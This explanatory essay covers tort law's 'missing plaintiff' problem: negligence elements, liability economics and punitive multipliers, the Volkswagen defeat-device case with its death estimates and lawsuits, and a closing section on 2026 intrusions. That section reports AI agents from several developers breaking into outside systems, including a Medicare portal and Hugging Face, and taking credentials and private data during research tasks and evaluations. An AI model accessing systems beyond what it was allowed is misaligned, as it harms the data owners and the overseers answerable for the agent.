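# When there is no injured party to sue: liability, bounties and the missing plaintiff

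## What a lawsuit for harm requires, and how the plaintiff can be missing

Tort is the part of private law that deals with civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. A driver who hits a pedestrian, a surgeon who operates carelessly and a newspaper that prints a damaging falsehood may each have committed a tort. The person harmed can sue, and a court that finds for them will usually order the wrongdoer to pay compensatory damages, a sum meant to make up for the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter, though rarely outside the United States.

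The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that in a tort suit, unlike a criminal prosecution, the aggrieved party rather than the state starts the case and receives any money awarded. The standard of proof is also lower. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to show only that the claim is more probably true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

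This arrangement depends heavily on the plaintiff. Sometimes someone has done a wrong or imposed a risk, but nobody is able, entitled or informed enough to sue. This is the problem of the missing plaintiff. Legislatures and scholars have built or proposed several substitutes: public officials who sue over damage to wildlife, citizens who sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money, agencies that pay informants, and private bounty hunters. A substitute has to do the work of an ordinary plaintiff, so this section covers that work first.

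### What the injured person has to do

Negligence, which means carelessly injuring another person, produces more litigation than any other tort. The plaintiff must prove every element of it, usually listed as duty, breach, causation, injury and damages.

Duty means that the defendant owed care to this plaintiff in particular, so carelessness towards the world at large is not enough. Other torts have a similar requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples. A buyer of a forged painting has no claim in fraud if the seller lied to somebody else. When a newspaper defames a man, his family and business partners have no claim in defamation, even if they lose more than he does.

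To prove breach, the plaintiff must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Good intentions are no defence. In the leading case, a farmer did his honest best with a hayrick that was in danger of catching fire, but he made matters worse and had to pay when the fire burned his neighbour's cottages. In a modern case, the evidence of breach (maintenance logs, internal tests, emails) is usually in the defendant's own files, and the plaintiff needs some reason to look for it.

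Many claims fail on causation. The test is whether the plaintiff would have escaped injury if the defendant had been careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, gives the example of a firm that puts a carcinogen into a stream. If someone living nearby develops cancer from another cause, the firm owes nothing. Courts sometimes relax this test. If two hunters fire carelessly towards a third and one pellet lodges in his eye, most common-law courts outside the United Kingdom hold both liable unless one can clear himself. But that plaintiff knows that somebody shot him and when, and he has only two suspects.

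The injury must be to something the law protects, such as the plaintiff's body, property, reputation or freedom of movement. The law does not protect a person's interest in the continued existence of things he merely relies on. In the standard example, a careless defendant wrecks the only bridge to an island. The island's shopkeepers lose their customers but cannot recover their losses unless they own the bridge.

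Finally, the plaintiff must put a figure on the loss and pay to prove it. In Shavell's model, a victim sues only when the harm exceeds the cost of suing, which includes the victim's time as well as the lawyers'. Someone who has lost $50 and would have to spend $5,000 to recover it sensibly decides not to sue.

Before any of the listed steps can happen, the injured person has to notice the harm. Most tort cases settle before trial, so the prospect of someone bringing a provable claim is largely what disciplines a careless firm. If no such person is likely to appear, the firm loses much of its incentive to take care.

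### Five ways the plaintiff goes missing

The loss may be too small or too hard to trace. Cars that emit more than the law allows will shorten some lives in a large city, but no family can tell whether a relative's life was among them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, said in *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that tort suits work well for concentrated harms and badly for pollution, where a tax may do better. Climate change is the extreme case. *Litigating Catastrophe*, a note in the California Law Review, quotes the legal scholar Douglas Kysar's observation that tort law developed around the idea of one party directly and exclusively injuring another. Greenhouse gas emissions come from everywhere and harm everyone decades later, so he calls them "the paradigmatic anti-tort". Even a large, well-funded plaintiff faces this problem. San Francisco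 and Oakland sued the five biggest investor-owned oil companies to make them pay for sea walls, but by the cities' own allegation those companies account for about 11 percent of fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions since the Industrial Revolution.

Victims may not know they were harmed. For example, an intruder, human or software, might copy a company's files and leave, and the company might never check. The company may have a valid legal claim, but it doesn't sue because it doesn't know the claim exists.

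Sometimes nobody owns what the wrongdoer destroyed. When an oil slick kills seabirds far from land, no one has a loss to claim for, because the birds belonged to no one. The island shopkeepers did have a loss they could describe to a judge, even if the judge would reject their claim.

The conduct may have created a risk that has not yet caused harm. If a chemical plant runs for ten years with a faulty valve and by luck nothing explodes, the neighbours cannot sue for damages over an explosion that did not happen. Criminal law punishes attempts, but tort law has no equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and philosophers have tried to explain why a careless person's liability should depend so heavily on how things happened to turn out.

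The victims may also all die, as when an accident kills a household and leaves no relative behind. Weil extends this to harms he calls "practically non-compensable", which include human extinction and disasters that would stop the courts from working. He also includes harms that leave plaintiffs but nobody able to pay them. A company that killed a million people, for example, would go bankrupt long before it had met the claims. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines as being unable to pay fully the amount for which one has been found liable. Shavell notes that this is realistic for both individuals and firms, since a judgment can easily exceed their assets and insurance combined.

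These gaps need different repairs. People who do not know they have been harmed, or whose losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer, often have a legal claim, and information or money might get it into court. Nobody has a claim to bring over the seabirds or the faulty valve, and more information would not make a lawsuit possible unless the law changed.

### A claimant created by statute

Legislatures have changed the law in this way before. On the usual account, an injured person's claim in tort lapsed at common law when that person died, and relatives could not sue for the death itself, a rule associated with *Baker v Bolton*, an English case from 1808. A careless carrier therefore faced lower damages for killing a passenger than for maiming one. Parliament responded with the Fatal Accidents Act 1846, which gave close relatives a claim for what the death had cost them.

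The Act created a new plaintiff by making wrongdoers pay for the family's loss. Such a claim still needs a surviving relative, and because it is based on what the family lost, it leaves out what the dead person lost. Weil told Filan that American tort judgments for a death tend to be lower than the figures regulators use for a human life, in large part because they do not count the value of the life to the person who was living it. He calls this a quirk that ought to be fixed.

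Legislatures have removed the right to sue over some harms, as well as granting it for others. New Zealand replaced negligence suits for personal injury with a public insurance scheme, and nearly every common-law country has removed the right to sue over a broad range of accidents at work.

### Accidents and hidden wrongs

Wrongdoers can also deliberately cause the plaintiff to be missing. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes non-criminal law as dealing mostly with accidents and "mild sloppy selfishness" among people who already have dealings with one another. In those cases the law can leave it to the person harmed to detect the violation and pursue it, and can make the loser pay cash. Hanson argues that this method fails against people who plan elaborately to take from others and who make themselves, their assets and the evidence hard to find.

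Each of those concealments defeats a different part of a lawsuit. If the culprit is hidden, the plaintiff has no one to sue. If the evidence is hidden, the plaintiff can't prove breach or causation. If the assets are hidden, a plaintiff who wins can't collect the award. *New Light on Punitive Damages* (1986), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, argues that when someone conceals a deliberate harm, an award equal to the victim's loss deters too little, because the wrongdoer's expected payment is often less than the immediate gain.

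Hanson uses the contrast to explain why societies have criminal law. Modern states assign detection to salaried police and prosecutors, give them special powers, and then constrain them with juries and rules of evidence because people don't fully trust them. He would pay private bounty hunters instead. His proposal expressly leaves non-criminal law alone, so applying the contrast to tort extends his argument. The extension is useful, though the contrast is less sharp than he makes it. A firm can cause a leak by accident and then hide it on purpose, and an ordinary negligence claim then has all the difficulties of a planned fraud. Even without concealment, the neighbours of a chemical plant whose owner publishes the state of the valve cannot recover damages for an explosion that has not happened.

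### Whether anyone else can take the plaintiff's place

The answer depends on what a plaintiff is for, and tort theorists have been arguing about that for decades.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American law professors, hold that tort law exists to give victims a way to proceed against those who wronged them. Mark Geistfeld's *Tort Law and Civil Recourse* treats this principle as the centre of their book *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). The argument for it comes from John Locke's social contract. The state forbids people to take revenge or seize compensation for themselves, so it owes them a forum in exchange. The review of *Recognizing Wrongs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a wrong gives the victim a power to call the wrongdoer into court, which the victim may choose not to use. The wrong does not by itself put the wrongdoer under a duty to pay. On this view the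 plaintiff is not an instrument for some further purpose, and a stranger who sued over my injury would be doing something other than tort, even if the suit did a lot of good.

Economists see the plaintiff as a means. The judge and scholar Richard Posner treats damages as the payment that induces someone to bring the case, and the plaintiff as a kind of private attorney general. The reasoning starts from the injurer's decision about how much to spend on safety. In the simplest model in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents*, let x be spending on care, q(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm that an accident does. The total cost to society is

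x + q(x)h

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. An injurer who must pay h after every accident faces exactly the same sum, and so chooses exactly that level of care. A negligence rule gets there by another road: the injurer pays only if care fell below the best level, and taking due care is cheaper than paying.

That calculation doesn't require the money to go to the victim. Victims also make choices that affect accidents, such as how carefully and how far they walk beside a road. Shavell shows in a footnote that no ordinary liability rule gets both injurers and victims to choose correctly how careful to be and how much of an activity to do. Both would choose correctly if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses, so in this model replacing the plaintiff with the state improves on ordinary liability. But the model assumes that the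 state learns of every accident and who caused it, and a victim who would receive nothing has little reason to report one.

Both accounts have trouble with existing law. Posner explains why the island shopkeepers cannot recover their lost trade by saying that their customers will spend the money elsewhere, so society loses nothing overall. But the shopkeepers would have recovered that loss if they had owned the bridge, even though their customers would still have gone elsewhere. Deterrence also gives a strong reason to charge people for creating risk even when no harm results, which tort law does not do. The philosopher Ernest Weinrib's deeper objection is that economists explain why the defendant should pay somebody and why the plaintiff should receive something, but never why this defendant owes this plaintiff.

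Posner and Guido Calabresi, another judge and a founder of the economic approach, accept that the recourse principle is true but object that it doesn't help a judge decide a case. New Zealand's scheme also poses a problem for the principle. If the state may abolish the right to sue for personal injury, the right looks like a grant that the state can withdraw, and the Lockean argument loses its force. If the state may not abolish it, New Zealand's scheme and workplace compensation laws across the common-law world wrong everyone they cover.

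Recourse theory better describes how the law treats a missing plaintiff, but economic theory is more useful for deciding what to do about one. Goldberg and Zipursky can explain why the seabirds have no claim, but they offer little advice on what to do about the birds. They need not oppose a public official who sues over the birds, though they would not call the suit redress. Dagan and Dorfman (2022), who comment on the book from a similar position in *From Civil Recourse to Class Action*, are more open to alternatives. They write that where a private right to sue is only a means, other devices may be necessary for doing justice, and possibly sufficient.

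### Suing afterwards or regulating beforehand

If the plaintiff is a means of controlling risk, we can ask when another means would work better. The standard answer is in Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper that the Journal of Legal Studies published in June 1984. He compares liability, which acts after harm, with safety rules that a public authority sets in advance, and identifies four considerations for choosing between them.

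A firm often understands its own risks better than an official does, and in those cases liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to the firm. Administrative cost is another consideration in liability's favor, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors are paid regardless. The other two considerations count against liability: the injurer might be unable to pay for the full harm, and might never be sued. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), treats the regulator's ignorance as the corresponding weakness of regulation, because it keeps rules from reducing risk by the right amount.

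Shavell concludes that societies are broadly rational to leave typical tort risks mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. This is persuasive, but it assumes that the regulator knows enough to write the rule. When a hazard is new to the authorities and unlikely to produce a plaintiff, the case for regulation is strong on two of his four grounds but weak on a third, the regulator's knowledge, which determines whether the rule will be any good.

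### Raising the damages, and where that stops working

If wrongdoers often escape liability, a simpler proposal than replacing the plaintiff is to charge those who are caught enough to make up for those who aren't. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

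The amount follows from the model above. Suppose that after an accident the wrongdoer pays only with probability p, and let D be the damages when payment does happen. The expected bill for each accident is pD, so the injurer now minimises x + q(x)pD instead of x + q(x)h. The two are the same when pD = h, which gives

D = h / p.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the idea of multiplying damages to offset the chance of escaping liability back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and illustrates it with an example. A firm's operations carry a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage, an expected cost of $60,000. Altering its operations would reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million and the expected cost to $50,000, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. If the firm has only a one-in-four chance of being held liable, however,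 its expected bill is $15,000 without the alteration and $12,500 with it. It will therefore spend no more than $2,500 on a change that is worth $10,000 to everyone else. Multiplying the damages by four brings the firm's expected bills back to $60,000 and $50,000.

Craswell himself thinks the multiplier is almost never necessary, because the formula assumes that p, the chance of liability, stays fixed whatever the firm does. In practice, worse conduct is often more likely to be punished. To extend his example, suppose the alteration also cut the chance of liability from 25 to 10 percent. The firm's expected damages would fall from $15,000 to $5,000, giving it the full $10,000 incentive without a multiplier. He adds that few legal systems calculate a multiplier case by case. American antitrust law triples the damages for every defendant, which matches the formula only when the chance of paying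 is one in three.

For the missing plaintiff the trouble lies at the other end of the scale, where p is very small. With harm of $6 million the formula gives:

| Chance of paying | Damages required | Expected payment per leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 million | $6 million |
| 25% | $24 million | $6 million |
| 1% | $600 million | $6 million |
| 0.01% | $60 billion | $6 million |
| 0 | no such sum | 0 |

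The judgment-proof problem soon arises in the lower rows. A firm with $50 million in assets and insurance cannot pay the required sum once p drops below 12 percent, and Weil puts the top of the present insurance market at around $10 billion. When p is zero, the firm's wealth no longer matters. Its expected payment is zero times D, which is zero even if a court sets damages at a trillion dollars. Its total cost is then just x, which is smallest when it spends nothing on care.

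The one partial exception is where p is zero only because each claim is too small to be worth a lawyer's time. A larger award may then bring in claimants, so that p rises with D. The same might happen where victims could learn of the wrong but have had no reason to look. In both cases, the larger award prompts someone who already had a right to sue. Nobody has that right in the cases of the seabirds, the lucky chemical plant and a disaster that leaves no survivors. The only way to raise p there is to give somebody the right to sue, and in the case of the disaster, to let them sue before it happens.

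## Volkswagen's emissions cheating: deaths that no family can trace

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. These gases form in hot engines and react in the air to produce fine particles and ozone, both of which shorten lives. By one estimate, the extra NOx from those years will have killed about 59 Americans early, but nobody can identify them. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars to other people for other wrongs.

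### How the software worked, and who found it

In an official emissions test, the car stands indoors with its driven wheels turning on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. A computer can easily recognise this, because a car whose wheels turn for half an hour while nobody steers is almost certainly on rollers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) September 2015 notice of violation, the engine software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect the test.

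The software used one set of engine settings when the readings matched a test and another at all other times, which changed how thoroughly the car cleaned its exhaust. Older models held NOx in a trap that the engine had to purge regularly by burning extra fuel, and newer ones sprayed urea into the exhaust to break the NOx down. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the full controls ran only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen eventually told regulators the cars had a second calibration meant only for certification tests. US law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

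Neither drivers nor the people who breathed the exhaust could notice the cheating. The EPA missed it too in its own checks on cars in use, which covered a few dozen vehicles a year. It was discovered after the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, contracted engineers at West Virginia University to measure what European diesel cars emitted on American roads. According to slides by their research centre, CAFEE (2019), the engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and serendipity played "a major role" in what followed.

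The engineers put a portable analyser in each of three cars and drove them on five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. Both passed comfortably on the rollers of California's test laboratory. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

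Thompson and colleagues called the cars A, B and C and warned against generalising from three vehicles. After the scandal broke, the university identified the two worst as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). They were a Jetta and a Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5. The BMW and the Passat both cleaned their exhaust with urea, so the technology alone could not explain the Passat's results.

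The measurements did not show what caused the gap, and regulators needed more than a year to get an explanation. Barrett, Speth and colleagues recount in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (2015) that a voluntary recall in December 2014 did not fix the problem, and that the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. Volkswagen disclosed the defeat device on 3 September 2015, and the two agencies made this public on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. An ordinary plaintiff could have demanded documents in a lawsuit, but could not have stopped the 2016 models from going on sale.

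### From exhaust to early deaths

Barrett and colleagues published their estimate six weeks after the announcement. They started with the West Virginia measurements, from which they calculated that an affected car emitted on average 0.93 grams of NOx per kilometre on the road, against 0.019 in the laboratory. From sales records and a model of how far cars travel as they age, they estimated that the fleet had covered 40.5 billion km by the end of 2015. The excess is then roughly

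(0.93 − 0.019) g/km × 40.5 billion km ≈ 37 million kg.

To estimate people's exposure, the researchers mapped the excess emissions across the country in 50 km squares, using official data on where diesel cars drive. They then used a model of atmospheric chemistry and weather to estimate the increase in fine particles and ozone where people live. They estimated the resulting deaths using a long-running American Cancer Society study that relates air quality to death rates from heart disease, lung disease and lung cancer.

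The team estimated that the emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths, about 51 of them from fine particles and the rest from ozone. Some of these deaths would come after 2015, because pollution can take years to kill. Steven Barrett told MIT News that the victims lose a decade or more of life on average. Using a mean value of $8.1 million per life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, the team put the cost at about $450 million. They also forecast another 140 deaths if the cars stayed on the road unrepaired, and calculated that a full recall during 2016 would prevent 130 of those.

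The figure of 59 deaths is imprecise. The team ran the calculation ten thousand times with different plausible inputs, and 95 percent of the results fell between 10 and 150. The emission rates came from 13 drives in only two cars. *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance* (2016) separately used the EPA's risk model and estimated 5 to 50 deaths for each year of operation, which is compatible with Barrett's figure but allows for a considerably higher total. The two studies support a toll in the tens or low hundreds, but they could not show that the emissions killed any particular person.

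They also cover only the United States. According to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, roughly eleven million cars worldwide had the engine type at the centre of the affair, so the American cars were about 4 percent of the total. The worldwide toll must be much larger, but scaling up 59 in proportion to the number of cars would not give it, because emission limits, traffic and population density differ between countries.

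### Why no family could sue

The people in such an estimate are statistical victims. There is good reason to think that they exist, but no way to tell who they are. Barrett and colleagues calculate that, at average American accident rates, a fleet driving as far as these Volkswagens would have been involved in about 280 road deaths over the same years. The family of someone killed in a crash knows the date, the place and usually the other driver, whereas the family of someone killed by the exhaust knows only that a relative died of heart disease or lung cancer, as many people do.

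A court asks whether the defendant's conduct more probably than not caused this death. Suppose that b people would have died of a condition anyway and the defendant's pollution adds e more. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, the chance that the pollution caused any one of the deaths is

P = e / (b + e).

P exceeds one half only when e is greater than b, so the defendant must have more than doubled the number of deaths. This is why lawyers in toxic chemical cases often argue over whether a study shows a doubled risk.

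Volkswagen's share of deaths was far below that. Barrett and colleagues cite an EPA estimate of about 160,000 deaths from fine particles and 4,300 from ozone in the United States in 2010. If that rate held from 2008 to 2015, the two pollutants killed about 1.31 million people over the eight years. The estimated 59 deaths from Volkswagen's excess emissions are 0.0045 percent of that total, or one in 22,000. The two figures come from different models that can easily disagree by a factor of two, but the family needs a share more than 11,000 times higher.

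Better evidence about an individual would hardly help. If a woman who died had lived beside a busy road and breathed a hundred times the average dose of Volkswagen's excess emissions, with ordinary exposure to everything else, the chance that those emissions killed her would still be under half a percent. If another family could prove that traffic fumes had killed their relative, the chance that Volkswagen's excess was responsible would be about one in 8,000, because another study that Barrett's team cites attributes about 58,000 deaths a year to emissions from American road transport.

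Counting victims is also difficult because data of this kind cannot fully distinguish a few people who each lost a decade from a larger number who each lost less. Barrett described the excess as "another small risk factor" on top of those everyone already has. If the exhaust brought many deaths forward by a few weeks each, more families would have a real grievance, but each would have even less to claim for and no better way to prove it.

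### Paying each family by probability

One response is proportional liability, under which a defendant pays each possible victim their loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. Victims no longer have to prove that this probability is above 50 percent. David Rosenberg, a professor at Harvard Law School, made a well-known case for this approach in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984).

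The idea works best with a moderate risk. If a factory raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 120, each patient has a one-in-six chance of being its victim. Under the usual rule, all 120 lose and the factory pays nothing. If the factory had raised the number from 100 to 210, each patient could show a probability of just over half, and it would pay for all 210 cancers after causing 110. Proportional liability corrects both errors. In the first case, each of the 120 patients receives a sixth of their loss, so the factory pays in total for the 20 cancers it caused.

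The total is also correct for Volkswagen, but the individual shares are tiny. The table divides the costs that Barrett and colleagues estimated for 2008 to 2015, first among the families of the 1.31 million people the two pollutants killed, and then among all of the country's roughly 320 million residents.

| Estimate | Early deaths | Total cost | Chance per pollution death | Payment per family | Payment per resident |
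|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | $72 million | 1 in 131,000 | $55 | $0.23 |
| Central | 59 | $450 million | 1 in 22,000 | $340 | $1.41 |
| High | 150 | $1.2 billion | 1 in 8,800 | $910 | $3.75 |

No family would hire an expert in atmospheric chemistry to recover $340. Rosenberg anticipated this and wanted courts to hear such claims as class actions, in which one suit covers everyone in the same position. But nobody has a list of the 1.31 million either, because death certificates rarely mention air pollution. The court would have to admit the family of everyone who died of a relevant heart or lung disease, which would shrink the payments further, or include the whole population and send cheques for $1.41, less than the cost of posting them.

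Proportional liability also does nothing to uncover the wrong, which was the harder part in this case. Weinrib's question of why this defendant owes this plaintiff has no good answer either, because nearly all the money would go to families Volkswagen had not harmed. Proportional liability would probably have worked for setting the sum. Once researchers had the emissions data, they needed only weeks to produce a defensible total with a credible range. But a court that used the method would in effect be imposing a fine, and it would need somebody to bring the case and a sensible recipient for the money.

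### A suit for everyone who breathed the air

The Association québécoise de lutte contre la pollution atmosphérique, an environmental group in Quebec, sued Volkswagen on behalf of everyone who had lived in the province between 2009 and 2015, more than eight million people. TJL's *Intervention in support of the Association québécoise de lutte contre la pollution* explains that the group sued for all residents because all of them had breathed the excess exhaust.

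The group relied on Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which guarantees a healthful environment. According to *Supreme Court of Canada Allows Environmental Class Action Seeking Only Punitive Damages*, a note by the Canadian law firm Goodmans, the group asked for $15 per person in compensation and $35 in punitive damages, about $420 million in all. It offered no evidence that any resident had suffered direct harm and did not plan to offer any at trial. The Quebec Superior Court therefore dismissed the claim for compensation. It let the claim for punitive damages go ahead because the law on purely punitive suits was unclear and a trial would provide the facts needed to settle it. In November 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Volkswagen's appeal by five votes to four.

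The majority held only that the lower court had been entitled to refuse Volkswagen an appeal, and did not decide whether a claim for punishment alone can succeed. Even so, a suit on behalf of the people exposed got past the first stage only after it had dropped any claim to compensate them for injury. The $35 demanded per person was not based on an estimate of deaths. According to Éducaloi's *Volkswagen Class Action for All Quebecers*, the money could have gone to anti-pollution measures instead of to residents.

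### The people who were paid

Car buyers had a far easier case. A buyer could produce a contract, a price and an advertisement for clean diesel, and did not need to prove that the exhaust had hurt anybody. In the United States, Volkswagen settled with buyers in federal cases that a California court handled together. In Canada, an Ontario judge ordered it to pay $2.1 billion to 105,000 people who had bought or leased the cars. Ottawa Business Journal's *Judge orders Volkswagen to pay $2.1B in class action suit* reports that each would receive between $5,100 and $8,000. Many could also return the car for its pre-scandal value, or keep it and have it modified.

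Governments did not need a victim either, because they were enforcing their own rules. Barrett and colleagues calculated that under the Clean Air Act the EPA could seek up to $37,500 for each car that did not match its certificate and $3,750 for each defeat device, or about $20 billion for the whole fleet. Volkswagen settled with federal and state authorities for less and pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

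The American settlement also created a mitigation trust, which pays for cleaner air instead of paying people for past harm. States use it to replace old diesel buses, lorries and engines, so that lower emissions in future make up for the excess pollution from Volkswagen's cars. Press reports in 2016 put the main settlement at up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back cars and compensating their owners, with about $2.7 billion for the trust.

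If those reports are right, the settlement came to around $30,000 per car. Barrett and colleagues put the lifetime cost of early deaths, with no recall, at about $2,800 per car, or $7,500 at the high end. By this measure, Volkswagen paid far more than the harm it caused. A court correcting for a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would have reached a similar total. But the settlement was based on used-car prices and statutory penalties, so it would have been much the same if the pollution had reached no one.

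The trust was more closely tied to the harm, because it was meant to offset the NOx that caused it. But it benefited other people, such as children riding cleaner school buses in 2020, rather than those who had already died. The recall and the buybacks probably did the most for potential victims. The team forecast that prompt repairs would prevent more than twice as many deaths as the cars had caused up to 2015.

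The buyers could stand in as plaintiffs largely by luck. If a power station had falsified its chimney readings and released the same gas over the same cities, it would have caused about as many deaths. But its customers would have received exactly the electricity they paid for, and only the government could have brought a case with any prospect of success. Volkswagen happened to tell several hundred thousand buyers the same lie it told regulators. Even so, the buyers sued only after engineers and officials had found the fraud. Their interests also differed from those of the people breathing the exhaust, since an owner who liked the way the car drove had little reason to want it altered.

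### Europe up to 2026

The European cases show how unreliable buyers can be as substitutes. In England, about 1.6 million claims that other carmakers had also fitted defeat devices reached a first judgment on 10 July 2026. The claimants argued that a lawful car's emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) explains that Lady Justice Cockerill rejected this and required proof that a device was meant to make the car behave differently when it recognised a test. She found no such device in the sample cars from Ford, Renault and Nissan, but found one in some Mercedes models and another in some models from the Peugeot and Citroën group. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports her view, however, that the Mercedes device did not make the emissions controls less effective.

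The court left damages for a separate trial, where the buyers were expected to argue that they had overpaid. Whether they overpaid has little to do with health. An owner might collect damages for a Mercedes with an unlawful device that added little pollution, but would have no claim over a car that polluted heavily with software that passed the judge's test.

Volkswagen reports that about 5,000 individual suits against it were still pending in Germany in early 2026, mostly from buyers who wanted damages or their money back. In the Netherlands, it signed a settlement in July 2025 that ended the class actions over the original engine. A French consumer organisation is suing on behalf of up to a million owners and lessees and wants Volkswagen to take the cars back or, failing that, to pay 20 to 30 percent of the purchase price. The largest remaining claims come from investors, who seek about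 €8.6 billion for a fall in the share price and argue that Volkswagen told the market too late. That sum is many times Barrett's estimate of what the American deaths cost.

Criminal courts have moved slowly. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, convicted four men of fraud and gave two of them unsuspended prison terms. All four appealed. The court provisionally halted the case against the former chief executive Martin Winterkorn, who is too ill to stand trial and has denied criminal responsibility. A fourth trial, of three former managers, stalled on its first day in November 2026 when one defendant failed to appear, according to dpa-AFX's *VW-Aktie in Grün* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that the last trial in the series opened later that month with six defendants. The court has set aside 150 hearing days for each of these two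 trials, up to the end of 2028.

The German charges are for fraud, so they too mainly concern deceived customers. A French indictment of February 2026 also includes environmental offences. Volkswagen contests the whole indictment and argues that its 2018 German fine already covers the cars sold in France.

The European suit that deals most directly with the exhaust asks for no damages. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental association, sued the German motor authority for approving a software update that still reduced exhaust cleaning at certain outdoor temperatures. The European Court of Justice had held in 2022 that such associations must be able to challenge these approvals, so Deutsche Umwelthilfe did not have to find a sick person to represent. The association won in 2023, and in September 2025 a higher court upheld the ruling on temperature and air pressure. Volkswagen and the authority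 are still trying to appeal.

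## AI agents in other people's systems in 2026: victims who did not know

In a series of intrusions in 2026, AI agents entered organisations' computer systems. AI agents are language models that work through a task by themselves, using software tools and often the internet. The victims could be identified, unlike the people who died from Volkswagen's exhaust, and they had lawyers, but some did not know that anyone had been in their systems.

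| Developer of the agents | What they entered | When | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Google | Outside systems | May | September |

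### Who noticed, and when the owners heard

The Medicare case had the longest documented delay. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June UTC), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the entry and at least 29 days after recording it.

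The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

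Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It cut off access on 13 July, two days after the agents had reached its production systems, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its own research systems led OpenAI to start an investigation. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, compared findings with Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI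 would have had much less evidence to compare with its own if Hugging Face had not kept good records and published what it found.

The same report describes smaller victims. The agents used an account on a storage service that the report calls only "Organization 1", and took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. They also downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account. In May, during work that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack, agents had already used Hugging Face users' login tokens, which the users had accidentally left exposed on the internet. An outsider cannot identify most of these people from the report, and so cannot tell them that they may have a claim.

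Less is public about the other developers. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security evaluations going back to April. In September, Google confirmed entries dating from May. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, so more disclosures may follow.

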